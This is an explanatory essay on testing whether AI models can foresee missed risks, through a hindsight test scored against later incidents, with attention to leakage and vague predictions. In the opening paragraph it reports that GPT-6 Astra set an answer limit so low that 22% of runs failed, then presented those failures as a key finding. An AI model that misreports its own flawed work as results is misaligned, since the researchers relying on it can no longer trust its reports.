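Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models could produce promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. They were generally better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The instructions didn't prompt it to consider whether its own set-up was broken, and it didn't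 raise the possibility itself.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. A person can partly correct the reliance on first attempts by asking for another, and repeated sampling automates this.

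### Why a proof is easier to find than a missing risk

AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A system capable of this could still overlook a simple loop between two ordering programs. Unlike the search for such a loop, work on a famous open problem starts with a question that mathematicians have already written down, and a computer can check a formal proof step by step.

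Checking makes repeated attempts extremely powerful. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

and the proof checker will pick out the one that worked. A risk that has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample is just as certain to appear somewhere in 1,000 samples. But no program can mark it as the one that matters. It will be one of 120 risks on the list, and the company gains nothing unless somebody recognises its importance.

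The lack of an answer key also makes this skill harder to train, but progress in mathematics may still be relevant. Writing a long proof usually requires finding many smaller questions that nobody had posed, and a model that is good at this may also be good at finding risks. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the improvement they measured may be a by-product of general progress, since AI companies may not yet be training models for research taste. The success in mathematics is a reason to test whether current models can find missing risks, rather than assume that they can or cannot.

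### A test against later incidents

The most direct test would use a model whose training data ends at an early date. The model would list the risks of AI, and researchers would compare the list with the incidents that happened afterwards. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI risks, although *HindSight* did something similar for research ideas. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose a model whose knowledge ends in, say, December 2022, and give it no access to the internet.
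2. The model answers the same question 1,000 times. The researchers merge the duplicates and keep the 50 highest-ranked risks.
3. Other people, who haven't seen the list, sort later incidents into types. They remove the types that had already happened before the cut-off.
4. Judges decide which types the list anticipated, without knowing whether a model or a person wrote it.
5. The judges do the same for a list of 50 risks that experts wrote before the cut-off.

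*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents, which could supply part of the answer key. A taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, reproduced in *The AI risk repository* (2024), could serve as the human list. It separates risks already observed from those only anticipated.

The taxonomy can also help measure how much a model adds to published work. If a model's list anticipates 14 types of incident, but 12 of them were already in published taxonomies, the model has added only two. Those two are the measure of how well it finds what people had missed, since it could have produced the other 12 by summarising what they had written.

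### Leaked knowledge and vague predictions

The test fails if the model knows what happened later, which could occur because the stated cut-off is wrong or because the developer trained the model further after that date. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI ran into this problem in a different experiment, which asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for speed. By the time the write-up was ready, newer models had probably seen the paper in training. For example, GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for the technique's abbreviation, "SDPO", which nobody had given it.

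Researchers could look for leaks by asking the model about unrelated events from after the cut-off, such as election results. They would also have to keep hindsight out of the other steps. A person or a modern model merging and ranking the old model's answers could favour risks now known to have come true. The wording of the question can also leak information, since "What could go wrong if lawyers use chatbots?" is a much bigger hint than "What could go wrong with chatbots?"

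Vague items cause the opposite problem, because they can match almost anything. "Criminals could misuse AI" matches hundreds of incidents but would hardly have helped anyone prevent one. One solution is to mix the real types of incident with an equal number of invented ones that are just as plausible, then subtract the number of matches with invented types from the number with real types. In this made-up example, there are 40 of each type.

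| | Typical item | Real types matched | Invented types matched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | "People could rely on false information from AI" | 30 | 28 | 2 (5%) |
| List B | "A lawyer could cite court cases that a chatbot made up" | 14 | 4 | 10 (25%) |

List A only appears twice as good, because its items also match the invented incidents and would have matched whatever happened. Writers need to keep the invented incidents plausible, since ones that are too strange would match nothing and make a vague list look precise. Some invented incidents may also have happened without anyone reporting them.

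Even a careful test would be limited by the gaps in the incident records. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* warns that its collection of incidents is probably not representative of real harms. A model would score well by listing the kinds of harm journalists write about, but would get no credit for listing slow changes or dangers that companies prevented.

Researchers would also learn little about today's models from an old model's score. To test today's models, they could save and date the models' lists now, then score them in two or three years. Waiting removes the risk of leakage, as it does for ForecastBench. In the meantime, researchers could score existing lists, as suggested for AHA! earlier. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) had language models generate possible effects of new AI technologies. Those lists,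 if the researchers kept them, would also be old enough to check.
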